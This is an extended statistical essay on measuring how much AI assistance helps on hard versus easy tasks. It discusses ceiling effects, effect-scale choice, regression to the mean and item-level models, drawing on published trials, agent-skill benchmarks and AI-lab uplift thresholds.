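The trial provides very little evidence about differences between subgroups. Hong and colleagues tested for them only on the first core task, because the later tasks had too few successes. They found no clear differences by prior biology experience, prior LLM experience or non-verbal reasoning.

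These tests were not very sensitive. For each additional standard deviation of biology experience, the odds ratio for LLM help was multiplied by an estimated 0.68, which would mean that less experienced people gained more. But the interval ran from 0.34 to 1.36, so the opposite is also possible. The experience scale also had a floor effect, with participants averaging less than 5 on a scale from 0 to 30, because the trial had deliberately recruited people with little experience. Many of those who had left the study did not take the reasoning test because it came at the end.

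### Strong baselines and lenient graders

Ceilings are common in evaluations of AI agents. *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) introduces SkillAudit, which tests "skills" (packages of instructions and code that an agent can load for a particular kind of work). An agent attempts each test scenario once with the skill and once without. An AI judge marks both attempts against the same checklist, and the gain is the difference in the share of items passed.

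If the agent passes every item without the skill, the gain can only be zero or negative. This happened in 23.9% to 50.3% of scenarios, depending on the combination of agent software and model, even though the scenarios were supposed to target things that agents could not already do.

With GPT-5.4, the 93 scenarios with baseline scores below 50% gained 64.8 points on average. The 384 with baselines above 80% gained 3.4 points on average, and two-thirds of them did not change. The paper concludes that skills help most where the agent needs help most. That may be true, but the ceiling limits the gain in the high-baseline group, and selection inflates the gain in the low-baseline group because the scenarios were sorted using the same single run that served as the baseline.

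The low-scoring scenarios gained 64.8 points with the skill. No score can exceed 100%, so they must have averaged at most 35% without it, at least 41 points below the overall average of 76%. If a single run had a reliability of 0.6, choosing scenarios for their low scores would by itself produce roughly 16 or more of those 64.8 points. A real gain would remain, but measuring it requires a fresh run without the skill.

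Graders can also create ceilings. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 388 employees of the retailer Gap, all of whom had the same AI tool. The experiment compared standard training in the tool with training that presented AI as a "thought partner". Each person then had to write a response to concerns about AI, and GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, graded each response out of 20.

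The AI grader gave full marks to 68.1% of the 210 documents that people produced. On a sample that people also graded, its average score was 17.3, compared with 11.8 from the human graders. The documents could have been much better, but the AI grader's scores were too close to the maximum to measure much improvement.

Average scores in the two groups did not differ significantly. Farach and colleagues then compared the shares of submitted documents with perfect scores, which were significantly different at 77.0% with the new training and 61.8% with the standard training. They acknowledge that they chose this cutoff after seeing the ceiling, and the difference was no longer significant at a cutoff of 17. A bigger problem is that 55% of the new-training group and 37% of the standard group submitted no document. Counting everyone assigned to each group, 34.5% of the new-training group and 39.2%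 of the standard group produced a perfect document, so the standard group had the higher share.

Human grading would probably have removed most of the ceiling, but the human raters' agreement with each other on this task was only 0.12, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Converting scores to another scale doesn't remove a ceiling effect, because test-takers who answer every question correctly give identical data and no scale can separate them. Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, simulated a test with increasingly able test-takers, until 24.7% of them answered every question correctly. Choi estimated their ability on a standard scale with no upper limit and on a new scale from 0 to 1. As the test became too easy, the number of distinct estimates among the top fifth fell from nearly 370 to about 43 on both scales.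 Within that group, the correlation between estimated and true rank fell from about 0.54 to 0.28.

### Checking each stratum

An invented example shows how a ceiling affects a comparison between strata. The test has a maximum score of 100, so anyone whose underlying performance is above 100 scores 100. In the control group, underlying performance is normally distributed within each stratum, with a mean of 90 for easy cases and 50 for hard ones, and a standard deviation of 15 in both. AI raises everyone's underlying performance by exactly 10 points.

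| | Easy, control | Easy, with AI | Hard, control | Hard, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 87.7 | 94.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Share at 100 | 25% | 50% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Standard deviation | 11.8 | 8.8 | 15.0 | 15.0 |

The measured lift is 6.3 points on easy cases and 10 on hard ones, although the AI helped both equally. This result does not come from luck or selection, so a fresh control run would produce the same result.

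The first check is to count the cases at the lowest and highest possible scores, separately for each stratum and for control and treatment. On multiple-choice tests, the bottom count should include every score at or below the chance rate. An overall count can hide the problem. In this example, only about 13% of all control scores are at the maximum. The cases at the limits should stay in the analysis, because dropping questions that both models always fail, as Cacioli did, removes the evidence that nothing improved.

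The next check is the spread of scores. If it is much narrower in one stratum than in the others, or narrows when people get AI, many scores may be close to the floor or ceiling. AI can also make people's work more alike, so a narrow spread is stronger evidence of a ceiling when many scores are at the maximum. With pass-or-fail scoring, this check requires several attempts per item or several items per person, because the spread of single attempts depends only on the pass rate.

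Finally, the evaluator should rescore the results. If there is a ceiling, a stricter standard, such as the requirement for consistent answers on Humanity's First Exam, may reveal differences. If there is a floor, an easier pass mark or partial credit may help. If the conclusion changes with the scoring, it reflects the choice of pass mark as much as the AI.

The evaluator should choose the alternative score before seeing which group it favours. After their trial ended, Hong and colleagues cut the pass mark on one task to a fifth of its original level because the original was unrealistic. They did not yet know which participants had used LLMs, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either group.

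Partial credit doesn't always reveal a hidden difference. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) asked 86 people to predict four moves by an AI playing a board game with 36 squares. For the four moves, 10, 3, 3 and 80 people predicted correctly, so accuracy was near the floor on three moves and near the ceiling on one. The researchers then gave partial credit based on how highly the AI had ranked the square each person chose.

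This moved the second and third predictions from the floor to the ceiling. On the second, 61.6% of people had chosen the same wrong square, which the AI ranked highly enough to earn an "A". The only significant difference between groups was on the first prediction, where people who had seen one pair of explanations did worse (p = 0.042). This is weak evidence because it was one of several comparisons.

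Koujalgi and colleagues call a floor artificial if it exists only because the scoring ignores near misses, and better scoring can remove it. But if nearly everyone gives the same answer, the scores will cluster under any sensible scoring method, and the floor or ceiling is real.

### Remedies and their limits

Graded milestones are usually the best remedy for a floor effect on a long task. They work best if the evaluator defines them in advance and spaces them evenly in difficulty. Hong and colleagues preregistered one milestone per task, but most came too late to separate people who made good early progress from people who made almost none. Very early milestones can be a poor guide to completion. The first of the 22 steps in each task was the participant's own report of having started, and an AI that gets more people to start does not necessarily get more people to finish.

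Time to completion can distinguish between people who all pass. On the first core task, the LLM group finished significantly sooner, by about six days on average, counting people who never finished as taking the whole period. The difference in pass rates was not quite significant (p = 0.059). But time is of little use when hardly anyone finishes. For all three tasks together, the averages were 51.9 days without LLMs and 52.0 with them, out of a possible 53, because nearly everyone in both groups was counted as taking the maximum.

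Adding items of medium difficulty gives a study more power for the same number of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, a trial needs about 105 people per group if the control success rate is 50%, and about 315 if it is 6.6%. But the extra items measure AI lift on medium tasks, and that lift may not carry over to the hard tasks that prompted the study.

The evaluator should choose these items using a pilot or other separate data, because choosing them by their control scores would reintroduce regression to the mean. Pilot results may still be misleading. Hong and colleagues ran pilot tests and consulted experts, yet expected almost three times the control success rate they observed.

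Statistical models can sometimes estimate what scores would have been without a limit. A censored regression treats a score of 100 as "100 or more" and uses the scores below 100 to estimate how high the others would have gone. In the invented example, it would recover the full 10-point lift on easy cases because their underlying performance is normally distributed. With real data, nobody can check the shape of the distribution above the limit. Choi's reanalysis of answers to the Law School Admission Test put people with perfect scores at 67%, 75% or 100% of full mastery, depending on the estimation method.

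Models can even increase the error. In one of Choi's simulations, a very able group took a complete test. The plain proportion of correct answers had a typical error of 5.4 points, while the two models had typical errors of 6.8 and 9.4 points because they pulled high scores toward the average of the less able population used to calibrate them.

A censored regression also cannot help when the only outcome is pass or fail, because the data don't distinguish between failures. The remaining option is to borrow information from easier tasks. Hong and colleagues did this after the fact with a model that pooled all five of the trial's tasks but allowed the effect of LLMs to differ between them. For the full three-task sequence, the model gave a risk ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, compared with a raw ratio of 0.79. The higher estimate depends on assuming that LLMs' effect on the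 easier tasks is a reasonable guide to their effect on the harder ones. The trial could barely test this assumption because it had only nine completions in total.

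## Choosing the scale on which easy and hard cases are compared

Whether AI appears to help more on hard cases can depend on whether lift is measured as a ratio or a difference, and both comparisons are correct. This is true even if an evaluator removes luck from the control scores, avoids floors and ceilings, and tests an unlimited number of cases. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 10% to 20% on hard cases and from 50% to 65% on easy ones. As a ratio, lift is larger on the hard cases, because their success rate doubled while the rate on easy cases rose by less than a third. As a difference, lift is larger on the easy cases, which gained 15 percentage points compared with 10 for the hard cases.

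### Four scales

Let p be the control success rate in a stratum and q the treated rate. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% success rate means odds of 0.25. Normalised gain is the net share of failures that the help turns into successes.

| Scale | Formula | Lift on hard items (10% to 20%) | With the same lift, easy items would go from 50% to |
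|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in points | q − p | 10 points | 60% |
| Ratio | q / p | 2 | 100% |
| Odds ratio | [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)] | 2.25 | 69.2% |
| Normalised gain | (q − p) / (1 − p) | 0.11 | 55.6% |

Each scale suits a different account of how the help works.

The difference in points is the same in every stratum if AI fixes one kind of failure that is equally common in all of them. If 10 in every 100 attempts in each stratum fail because people misread the units, and AI catches every such mistake, every stratum gains 10 points.

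The ratio of the success rate with AI to the success rate without it is the same for easy and hard items if success takes two steps and AI improves only the step that is equally hard on every item. Suppose people find the right document half the time, and hard items are hard because the document is difficult to interpret. If AI always finds the document, the success rate doubles at every level of difficulty.

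Normalised gain stays constant if AI turns a fixed share of failures into successes, as an independent second attempt would. An AI that does this for one failure in nine adds 10 percentage points where 90% of attempts fail and 5.6 where 50% fail. In this case, hard items gain more points only because they have more failures to turn into successes.

Many test designers use a logistic model in which the logarithm of the odds of success equals the person's ability minus the item's difficulty. If AI adds a fixed amount to ability in this model, the odds ratio is the same for easy and hard items.

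### Novices on two biology tests

The same reversal appears in the results of Zhang and colleagues, who tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks. The ten participants without science backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern, so AI access was not randomly assigned for each question. They also knew when they had AI, and may have tried harder or expected more of themselves when they did.

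Two of the eight sets, the Virology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, share a format and a limit of 90 minutes per question. In both, people must select every correct option and no incorrect ones.

| | Virology | Human pathogens | Which gained more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 5.1% | 10.4% | |
| With LLMs | 27.7% | 41.3% | |
| Difference | 22.6 points | 30.9 points | Human pathogens |
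| Ratio | 5.4 | 4.0 | Virology |
| Odds ratio | 7.1 | 6.1 | Virology |
| Normalised gain | 0.24 | 0.34 | Human pathogens |

Virology was the harder test for unaided novices, and AI helped more there when lift is measured by ratio or odds ratio, but not when it is measured in points or normalised gain.

The samples are also small. The study used 60 virology questions and 40 pathogen questions, with two participants per question. If half the virology answers came from people without AI, 5.1% represents about three right answers. One more right answer would cut the ratio from 5.4 to about 4, and one fewer would raise it to about 8, while the difference would change by less than two percentage points either way. But the scales would disagree just as much if a much larger study found the same four percentages.

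Across all eight sets, the abstract reports that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without. This figure is an odds ratio. Zhang and colleagues label its 95% interval, 2.63 to 6.87, as an odds-ratio interval, and the adjusted accuracies of about 5% and just over 17% fit that reading. Starting from 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 leads to 18%, whereas a true ratio of 4.16 would lead to 21%. The ratio of accuracies is therefore about 3.6. To convert an odds ratio to a ratio, divide it by

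1 − p + p × (odds ratio)

The overstatement is modest here because the control rate is low. With a control rate of 40%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would mean aided people were only 1.8 times as accurate. On one of the study's coding tasks, scores averaged 16.7% without LLMs and 77.8% with them. The ratio of those scores is 4.7, but treating them as success rates gives an odds ratio of 17.5.

### Uplift thresholds stated as multiples

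No success rate can exceed 100%, so the largest possible ratio is 1/p, where p is the control group's success rate. An AI that makes everyone succeed achieves a ratio of 20 where the control rate is 5%, but only 1.25 where it is 80%. Ratios can therefore be much larger on hard items than on easy ones. They are also unstable when the rates are near zero, as in the laboratory trial. When the control rate is zero, the ratio is undefined, as on another of the novice study's coding tasks, where neither group scored at all.

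The upper limit matters when a company uses a multiple as a safety threshold. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Groups of 8 to 10 people used either the internet alone or both the internet and Claude, and Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 5× or more would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8× or less would keep risk acceptable.

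The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from every aided participant would have produced an uplift of only 4×, below the 5× threshold. Anthropic also listed an alternative threshold, "raw uplift ≥ 0.8", without defining it. If this meant a rise of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach, because scores could rise only 75 points above the control average. If it meant an average score of 80%, it was possible to reach and corresponded to an uplift of 3.2×.

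People with Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of about 2.5×. This was below even the 2.8× threshold, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards, so the unreachable threshold did not lead the company to declare the model safe. The multiple was also very uncertain. Anthropic gives the control average as 25% ± 13%. If that range is the uncertainty of the average, a 63% score could mean an uplift of anywhere from 1.7× to 5.3×.

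In November 2025, Anthropic ran a different trial for Claude Opus 4.5 with PhD-level experts. It preregistered an uplift threshold of more than 2× and a separate threshold for critical failures. The aided group averaged 0.668 out of 1, or 1.97× the control score. The control score was therefore about 0.34, and a perfect score would have been an uplift of about 2.9×. The 2× threshold was reachable, and the aided group missed it by about 0.01. Both groups had four days, compared with two in the earlier trial of Opus 4. The extra time raised the control score, which lowered the maximum possible uplift.

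Anthropic continued to run uplift trials in 2026, including one for Claude Opus 4.6. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives average scores in that model's virology trial of 0.27 for the control group and 0.68 for people using the model as an agent. The aided score is 2.5× the control score, well above the 2× threshold from November, even though it was almost the same as with Opus 4.5. Most of the difference between the two trials' multiples comes from the control groups, whose scores could have differed because of a change in the time limit, the participants or the grading.

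Anthropic based its later 2026 conclusions on overall judgement rather than a single multiple. In *Claude Fable 5*, the system card that also covers Claude Mythos 5, the company judges that Mythos 5 does not cross its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the company used several human-run and automated evaluations to reach the same conclusion about the next model. This approach avoids the problem of an unreachable threshold, but an overall judgement is harder for outsiders to check than a number the company fixed in advance.

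### Normalised gain in agent evaluations

Normalised gain is common in studies of agent skills. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, aiming for three attempts at each task with skills and three without. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a lift of 16.6 points and an average normalised gain of 25.5%.

The choice of scale affects which models seem to benefit most. With the same agent software, skills raised the pass rate of MiniMax M2.7 from 18.1% to 34.9% and that of GPT-5.5 from 51.5% to 67.3%. MiniMax, the weaker model, gained slightly more in percentage points (16.8 against 15.8), and its pass rate rose by a considerably larger factor (1.9 against 1.3). But GPT-5.5's failure rate fell by a larger proportion (32.6% against 20.5%).

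Li and colleagues take normalised gain from the physicist Richard Hake, who used it in 1998 to compare 62 introductory physics courses. Hake defended it by showing that students tended to gain fewer points in courses with higher starting scores (a correlation of −0.49), while normalised gain had almost no correlation with starting scores (+0.02). It therefore allowed a fairer comparison between courses with strong and weak students.

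That result may not carry over to AI agents. *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* reports that the point gain from skills falls steeply as the agent's unaided score rises, with a correlation of −0.90 across six set-ups. It concludes that skills become less useful as models get stronger, but acknowledges that stronger models have less room to improve. Dividing each gain by that room changes the correlation to about +0.58. With only six set-ups, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance, so the data don't show that skills fix either a larger or a smaller share of stronger agents' failures.

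Normalised gain can't exceed 1, but it can be arbitrarily negative when the baseline success rate is close to 100%. If one item's success rate rises from 10% to 20% and another's falls from 90% to 80%, the overall rate is unchanged, but the two normalised gains are +0.11 and −1, which average −0.44. An evaluator should therefore calculate normalised gain from the average rates in a stratum rather than average the gains of individual items.

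### Interactions that disappear

Statisticians call a difference in effect between groups an interaction, such as a larger lift on hard items than on easy ones. In his 1978 paper *On Interpretation of Interactions*, the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus argued that many interactions are uninformative about the process a researcher wants to study.

Loftus wrote about memory experiments, in which researchers measure the share of words people recall to test theories about something they can't observe, such as the strength of a memory. They can reasonably assume that stronger memories lead to more recall, but not that each extra point of recall reflects the same increase in strength. An interaction in recall may therefore disappear if researchers stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, without changing the order of the scores.

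Suppose the quality of answers in the novice study follows a normal distribution, and an answer is right if its quality passes a fixed cutoff. Average quality on the virology test was then 1.635 standard deviations below the cutoff without LLMs and 0.592 below with them. On the pathogen test, it was 1.259 below without LLMs and 0.220 below with them. Both lifts are 1.04 standard deviations, so the interaction vanishes on this scale. However, nobody knows whether the normal curve describes these answers better than the logistic curve behind the odds ratio.

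Some interactions remain under any such change of scale. In SkillsBench, GLM 5.1 rose from 32.7% to 58.4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 41.1% to 48.2%, with the same agent software. Because GLM 5.1 started lower and finished higher, it gained more on any scale that keeps scores in the same order, apart from sampling error. But if the group that starts lower also finishes lower, and help improves both groups, some scale will make the two gains equal.

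In *On the Interpretation of Removable Interactions*, a 2012 follow-up, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues surveyed psychologists, textbooks and a year of articles in one journal, and concluded that researchers in the field were still generally unaware of the problem.

In *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification in Analysis of Statistical Interactions* (2022), Benjamin Domingue and colleagues simulated outcomes from processes with no interaction, then analysed the data with ordinary linear models. They often found interactions anyway when the outcome was pass or fail, or had a limit that cut off high or low values.

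Suppose AI adds one unit to everyone's ability in the logistic model. Success rates then rise from 5% to 12.5% on hard items and from 50% to 73.1% on easier ones. In a linear model, the estimated lift is 15.6 points larger on the easier items, and a larger sample only makes this difference more statistically significant.

Replacing the linear model with a logistic one removes this interaction, but only because the example assumes a logistic process. If AI instead turns a fixed share of failures into successes, an interaction will appear in a logistic model but not in normalised gain. The interaction in points does reflect a real difference in outcomes. A manager who gives AI to people doing 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones will see more extra successes on the easy tasks, but it would be a mistake to infer that AI adds more to people's ability on those tasks.

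### Whether odds ratios carry over to new cases

Medical researchers have a similar dispute about effect measures. They often want to use a trial to predict how well a treatment will work in patients who are sicker or healthier than those in the trial. This is easiest if some measure of the effect stays the same at every baseline risk.

Suhail Doi and colleagues argued for the odds ratio in *Questionable Utility of the Relative Risk in Clinical Research*. The risk ratio, or ordinary ratio, moves toward 1 as the outcome becomes more common, even if the odds ratio stays the same. Doi and colleagues concluded that the risk ratio depends on the baseline risk as well as the strength of the effect, and supported this with data from about 140,000 trials. They recommended estimating the odds ratio, then using it to calculate the risk for patients with any given baseline.

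Mengli Xiao and colleagues replied in *Odds Ratios Are Far from "Portable"* that Doi and colleagues' argument was circular. Doi and colleagues had assumed a process that keeps the odds ratio constant, then shown that the risk ratio varies under it. If the true process keeps the risk ratio constant, the odds ratio varies. Xiao and colleagues examined 20,198 published meta-analyses (studies that combine several trials) and found that neither measure was reliably independent of baseline risk. They recommended that researchers report how the effect changes with baseline risk.

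Xiao and colleagues have the stronger case, because we can't work out by arithmetic which measure stays constant under a real treatment. Still, the odds ratio has a practical advantage, since applying it never gives a success rate above 100%.

Another drawback of the odds ratio is that it can differ between strata even when AI multiplies the odds of success equally on every item, because the strata contain different mixes of items. Suppose half the items in a stratum have a control rate of 10% and half have 90%, and AI multiplies the odds of success by 4 on every item. The rates rise to 30.8% and 97.3%, so the stratum as a whole goes from 50% to 64%, an odds ratio of only 1.8. In another stratum where every item starts at 50%, the same help would give an odds ratio of 4.

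Anders Huitfeldt and colleagues defended a third option in *Shall We Count the Living or the Dead?* (2021), reviving a proposal that Mindel Sheps made under the same title in 1958. In their view, the right measure depends on what the treatment does. If it turns a fixed share of failures into successes, whatever the baseline, the ratio of failure rates stays constant, and so does normalised gain, which is one minus that ratio. If it turns a fixed share of successes into failures, the ratio of success rates stays constant. For AI, this suggests using normalised gain when people mostly benefit and the ratio of success rates when bad advice mostly misleads people who would have succeeded alone. The argument is weaker when AI has both effects, as it often does.

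### Matching the scale to the decision

If a decision depends on how many extra successes AI will produce, the evaluator should use the difference in percentage points. AI would produce about 226 extra right answers per 1,000 attempts at virology questions and 309 per 1,000 attempts at pathogen questions. An organisation choosing where to offer AI first needs those numbers, whatever process produced them.

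The ratio measures how many times more often attempts succeed with AI, which is useful when nobody knows how many people will try. If AI triples the success rate for a rare kind of attack and the number of attempts stays the same, the number of successful attacks triples. The evaluator should always report the control rate beside the ratio, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.3% and a rise from 20% to 60% are both threefold. Anyone who sets a threshold as a multiple of the control rate p should first check that the multiple is below 1/p, since a success rate can't exceed 100%.

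Normalised gain is useful for decisions that depend on the consequences of failures. If staff must redo every task that an agent fails, a normalised gain of 0.33 means they have a third less work to redo.

The odds ratio is a reasonable starting point for predicting the effect at an untested baseline, but an evaluator should compare its prediction with those from other scales. Suppose unaided people score 20% on a new test. Assuming the same lift as on the pathogen test, the predicted score with AI is 48% by normalised gain, 51% in points, 60% by odds ratio and 79% by ratio. If the decision depends on where the score falls within that range, the evaluator needs data from the new test.

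If a claim that hard cases gained more doesn't name a scale, it should hold on all four. When AI helps in both strata, two comparisons are enough to check this. If the stratum with the lower control rate has the higher normalised gain, it also gained more in points, by ratio and by odds ratio. If the stratum with the higher control rate has the higher ratio of treated to control rate, it gained more on all four scales. In any other case, the answer depends on the scale, so the evaluator should name the one that fits the decision, preferably before seeing the results. The evaluator should also publish the control and treated rates for each stratum so that readers can calculate the other measures.

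## Estimating the lift in each stratum and reporting it

The earlier benchmark has 200 questions, whose true control rates follow a Beta(2, 6) distribution. In this version, the help has a real effect and turns 20% of failures into successes, so a question with a control rate of p has a treated rate of p + 0.2(1 − p). The evaluator collects five control answers and five treated answers per question.

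The average control rate is 25%, so the true lift across all questions is 0.2 × 75, or 15.0 points. Harder questions gain slightly more. The 64 questions that scored 0 out of 5 have an average true rate of 15.4%. The help adds 0.2 × 84.6, or 16.9 points, which raises their average to 32.3%.

An evaluator who subtracts the original zero from that treated score will report a lift of 32.3 points, nearly twice the true lift. The same mistake makes the other 136 questions appear to gain 6.9 points instead of 14.1. The hard questions then appear to have gained 25 points more than the rest, when the real difference is under 3 points.

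### Splitting the control answers

Split sampling fixes this by sorting the questions with three of the control answers and measuring the control score with the other two. About 93 questions score 0 out of 3. They average 18.2% on the other two answers and 34.5% with help, a lift of 16.4 points.

This differs from 16.9 because three failures are weaker evidence of difficulty than five. The 93 questions include the 64 with five failures, plus about 30 with failures on all three sorting attempts and at least one later success, which are easier on average. Both figures are correct, but they describe different subsets, so the evaluator should say how many failures a question needed to count as hard.

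Splitting also reduces precision, because it leaves fewer answers for measuring the control score. The next table shows the trade-off for a single split, with five treated answers per question.

| Control answers used for sorting | Questions with none right | Control score on the other answers | Lift (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 117 | 20.0% | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| 3 of 5 | 93 | 18.2% | 16.4 | 3.5 |
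| 4 of 5 | 76 | 16.7% | 16.7 | 4.7 |

The evaluator can recover most of the lost precision by averaging over every possible split of the answers, much as Abadie and colleagues average over splits of people. There are ten ways to choose three answers out of five. A question with no right answers is in the hard subset in all ten, a question with one right answer in four, and a question with two right answers in one. Averaging over the ten splits leaves the expected lift at 16.4 points and cuts the standard error from 3.5 to 2.7. Getting the same precision from a fresh control run would take about 470 more answers.

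### Shrinking the control scores

Another approach keeps all five answers together and corrects for luck by moving each control score x toward the overall mean m, using the regression-to-the-mean formula m + r(x − m), where r is the reliability. With a mean of 25% and a reliability of 0.385, a score of zero becomes 15.4%. The treated scores need no correction because they were not used to choose the questions. The true lift on the questions that scored 0 out of 5 is the treated score of 32.3% minus 15.4%, or 16.9 percentage points.

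Shrinkage depends on a good estimate of reliability. With 200 questions and five answers each, a typical error in r would be 0.07, which would move the estimated lift by nearly 2 points.

The accuracy of the shrinkage estimate also depends on the shape of the difficulty distribution. The formula is exact for a Beta distribution, but it can be wrong for others. If half the questions are impossible for the model and it has a 50% chance on each of the others, the mean is still 25% and the reliability of a five-answer score is 0.71. The formula then estimates a true success rate of 7.1% for questions that score zero. Almost all of those questions are impossible, so their true average is only 1.5%. If the help again turns 20% of failures into successes, the real lift on these questions is 19.7 points and the shrinkage estimate is 14.1, so the correction removes 5.6 points of real lift.

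### A joint model of difficulty and effect

Shrinkage corrects the control scores and then leaves the evaluator to compare strata. A joint model estimates each item's difficulty and its response to help at the same time. Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues (2024), in *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression*, set out such a model for clinical trials. For right and wrong answers, it is

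log odds of a right answer = a + b + T(β + d)

Here a is the person's ability and b is the item's easiness. T is 1 with help and 0 without. β is the effect of help on an average item, and d is the amount by which this item's effect differs from the average. In this model, a is normally distributed across people, and b and d are jointly normal across items with correlation ρ. If the study compares conditions for a single AI model, a is a constant.

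A negative ρ means help raises the odds of success more on harder items. The model separates luck in individual answers from b and d, so ρ describes lasting properties of the items. But the correlation between raw control scores and raw gains is negative even when help has no effect.

Software fits the model by finding the values of β, ρ and the spreads of a, b and d that make the observed answers most probable. The evaluator then uses the fitted model to predict each item's success rate with and without help, and averages the difference within each stratum. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler model of this kind in their study of novices. For right-or-wrong outcomes, they averaged over the range of question difficulties to convert log odds back to success rates.

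That conversion affects how steeply the lift falls as the control rate rises. In the 200-question example, the odds ratio falls from 6.0 for a question with a 5% control rate to 1.5 for one with a 50% rate, so the model will estimate a strongly negative ρ. In points, the lift falls less steeply, from 19 to 10. The example also breaks the model's assumption that b and d are jointly normal, because that implies a straight-line relation between them and theirs is curved.

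Letting the effect vary between items also gives a more accurate measure of uncertainty. In simulations, Gilbert and colleagues found that ignoring this variation can make standard errors as much as 50% too small. They also applied the model to data from 24 antidepressant trials, in which 5,313 patients were rated on 17 symptoms. The standard deviation of the drugs' effects across symptoms was nearly as large as the average effect.

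Their simulations also show how differences between items can look like differences between people. Suppose AI helps more on easy items, and helps everyone equally on a given item. Weak participants are often unsure of the easy items, so the help changes many of their answers. Strong participants already get those items right and have more to gain on hard items, where the AI helps less. Total scores will make weak participants appear to respond better to AI, and only item-level data can correct this.

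People can vary in their response too. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* tested a related model that gives everyone the same effect.

 The estimates in that 2025 paper became substantially biased once the simulated effects varied even mildly from person to person.

#### When the difficulty distribution is wrong

Most software assumes that difficulty is normally distributed, with a single peak, but on real benchmarks the distribution often has two. When it does, the joint model makes the same sort of error as shrinkage does on the benchmark where half the items are impossible.

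Vu, Hui and colleagues (2024), in *Random Effects Misspecification and its Consequences for Prediction*, studied this problem by fitting models that assume a distribution with one peak to data with several. Predictions for individual groups, which here would be questions, almost always had larger errors than they did with the right distribution. The difference was greatest when each group had few observations. Errors also tended to be larger for groups near one of the true peaks, where the hopeless questions in a benchmark would be.

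Other researchers are less worried about assuming the wrong shape. *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution* (2012) reviews evidence that doing so has only a modest effect on the average prediction error. It also finds that the shape of the predicted values depends heavily on the assumed shape, so a smooth, single-peaked chart of estimated difficulties is poor evidence that the real difficulties are distributed that way. An average error over all items can also hide larger errors on the hardest ones, which matter most when the evaluator's claim is about those items. *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials* (2026) reports that a logistic model's predictions of benefit were least accurate for people with very high or very low baseline risk.

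Medical researchers use a similar joint model, called control rate regression, to test whether a treatment works better in trials whose untreated patients did worse. Guolo (2018), in *Improving likelihood-based inference in control rate regression*, notes that researchers usually assume normal distributions for mathematical convenience, and lists more flexible alternatives, such as mixtures of normal distributions. In Guolo's simulated analyses of 5, 10 and 20 trials, the usual 95% intervals contained the true slope substantially less than 95% of the time, though a mathematical correction largely fixed this. A benchmark analysis with only a few task groups would have the same problem.

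The best safeguard is to run split sampling as well, since it requires no assumption about the shape of the difficulty distribution. If the two lift estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the evaluator should trust the one from split sampling.

### Relating change to the average of both scores

In 1962, the medical statistician P. D. Oldham proposed a simpler method, which relates each case's change to the average of its first and second scores instead of to its first score. Bad luck in the first score raises the change and lowers the average, while good luck in the second raises both. If the two scores are equally noisy, these effects cancel. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* points out that the resulting correlation is zero exactly when the two sets of scores have equal variance.

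Unequal variances can have other causes, though. Suppose control ability has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the gain from help has a standard deviation of 6 points and is independent of ability. People who gain more will also tend to have higher averages, because the average includes their gain. Oldham's method then gives a correlation of +0.29, suggesting that stronger people benefit more, even though the true correlation between ability and benefit is zero.

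Oldham's method also fails in the 200-question example. Lift falls steadily as the control rate rises, but Oldham's correlation is +0.04. The help moves success rates closer to 50%, where right-or-wrong answers are noisiest, so the treated scores vary slightly more than the control scores.

Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, explain that Oldham's method answers a different question, namely how change relates to the level halfway between the two measurements. They simulated the growth of 500 children and found that the method missed the true correlation between starting value and change in most scenarios. A correction by Blomqvist was right on average, provided that the researchers knew how noisy the measurements were:

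corrected slope = (raw slope + k) / (1 − k)

Here k is the share of variation due to measurement error, or 1 − r. In the 200-question example, a regression of gain on control score has a slope of −0.692, and k is 0.615. The corrected slope is −0.2, which is the true slope when help turns 20% of failures into successes. Evaluators who want a single number for how lift changes with difficulty should use this correction rather than Oldham's method. If they underestimate k, some of the negative slope caused by measurement error will remain.

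### Checks that should show no lift

An evaluator can test an analysis by running it on data in which nothing improved, most directly by replacing the treated answers with a second set of control answers. Every stratum should then show a lift of about zero. The naive analysis fails this test because it shows a lift of 15.4 points on the questions that scored 0 out of 5. The raw correlation between control score and gain also fails, since it is −0.57 when the help works and −0.55 when there is no help.

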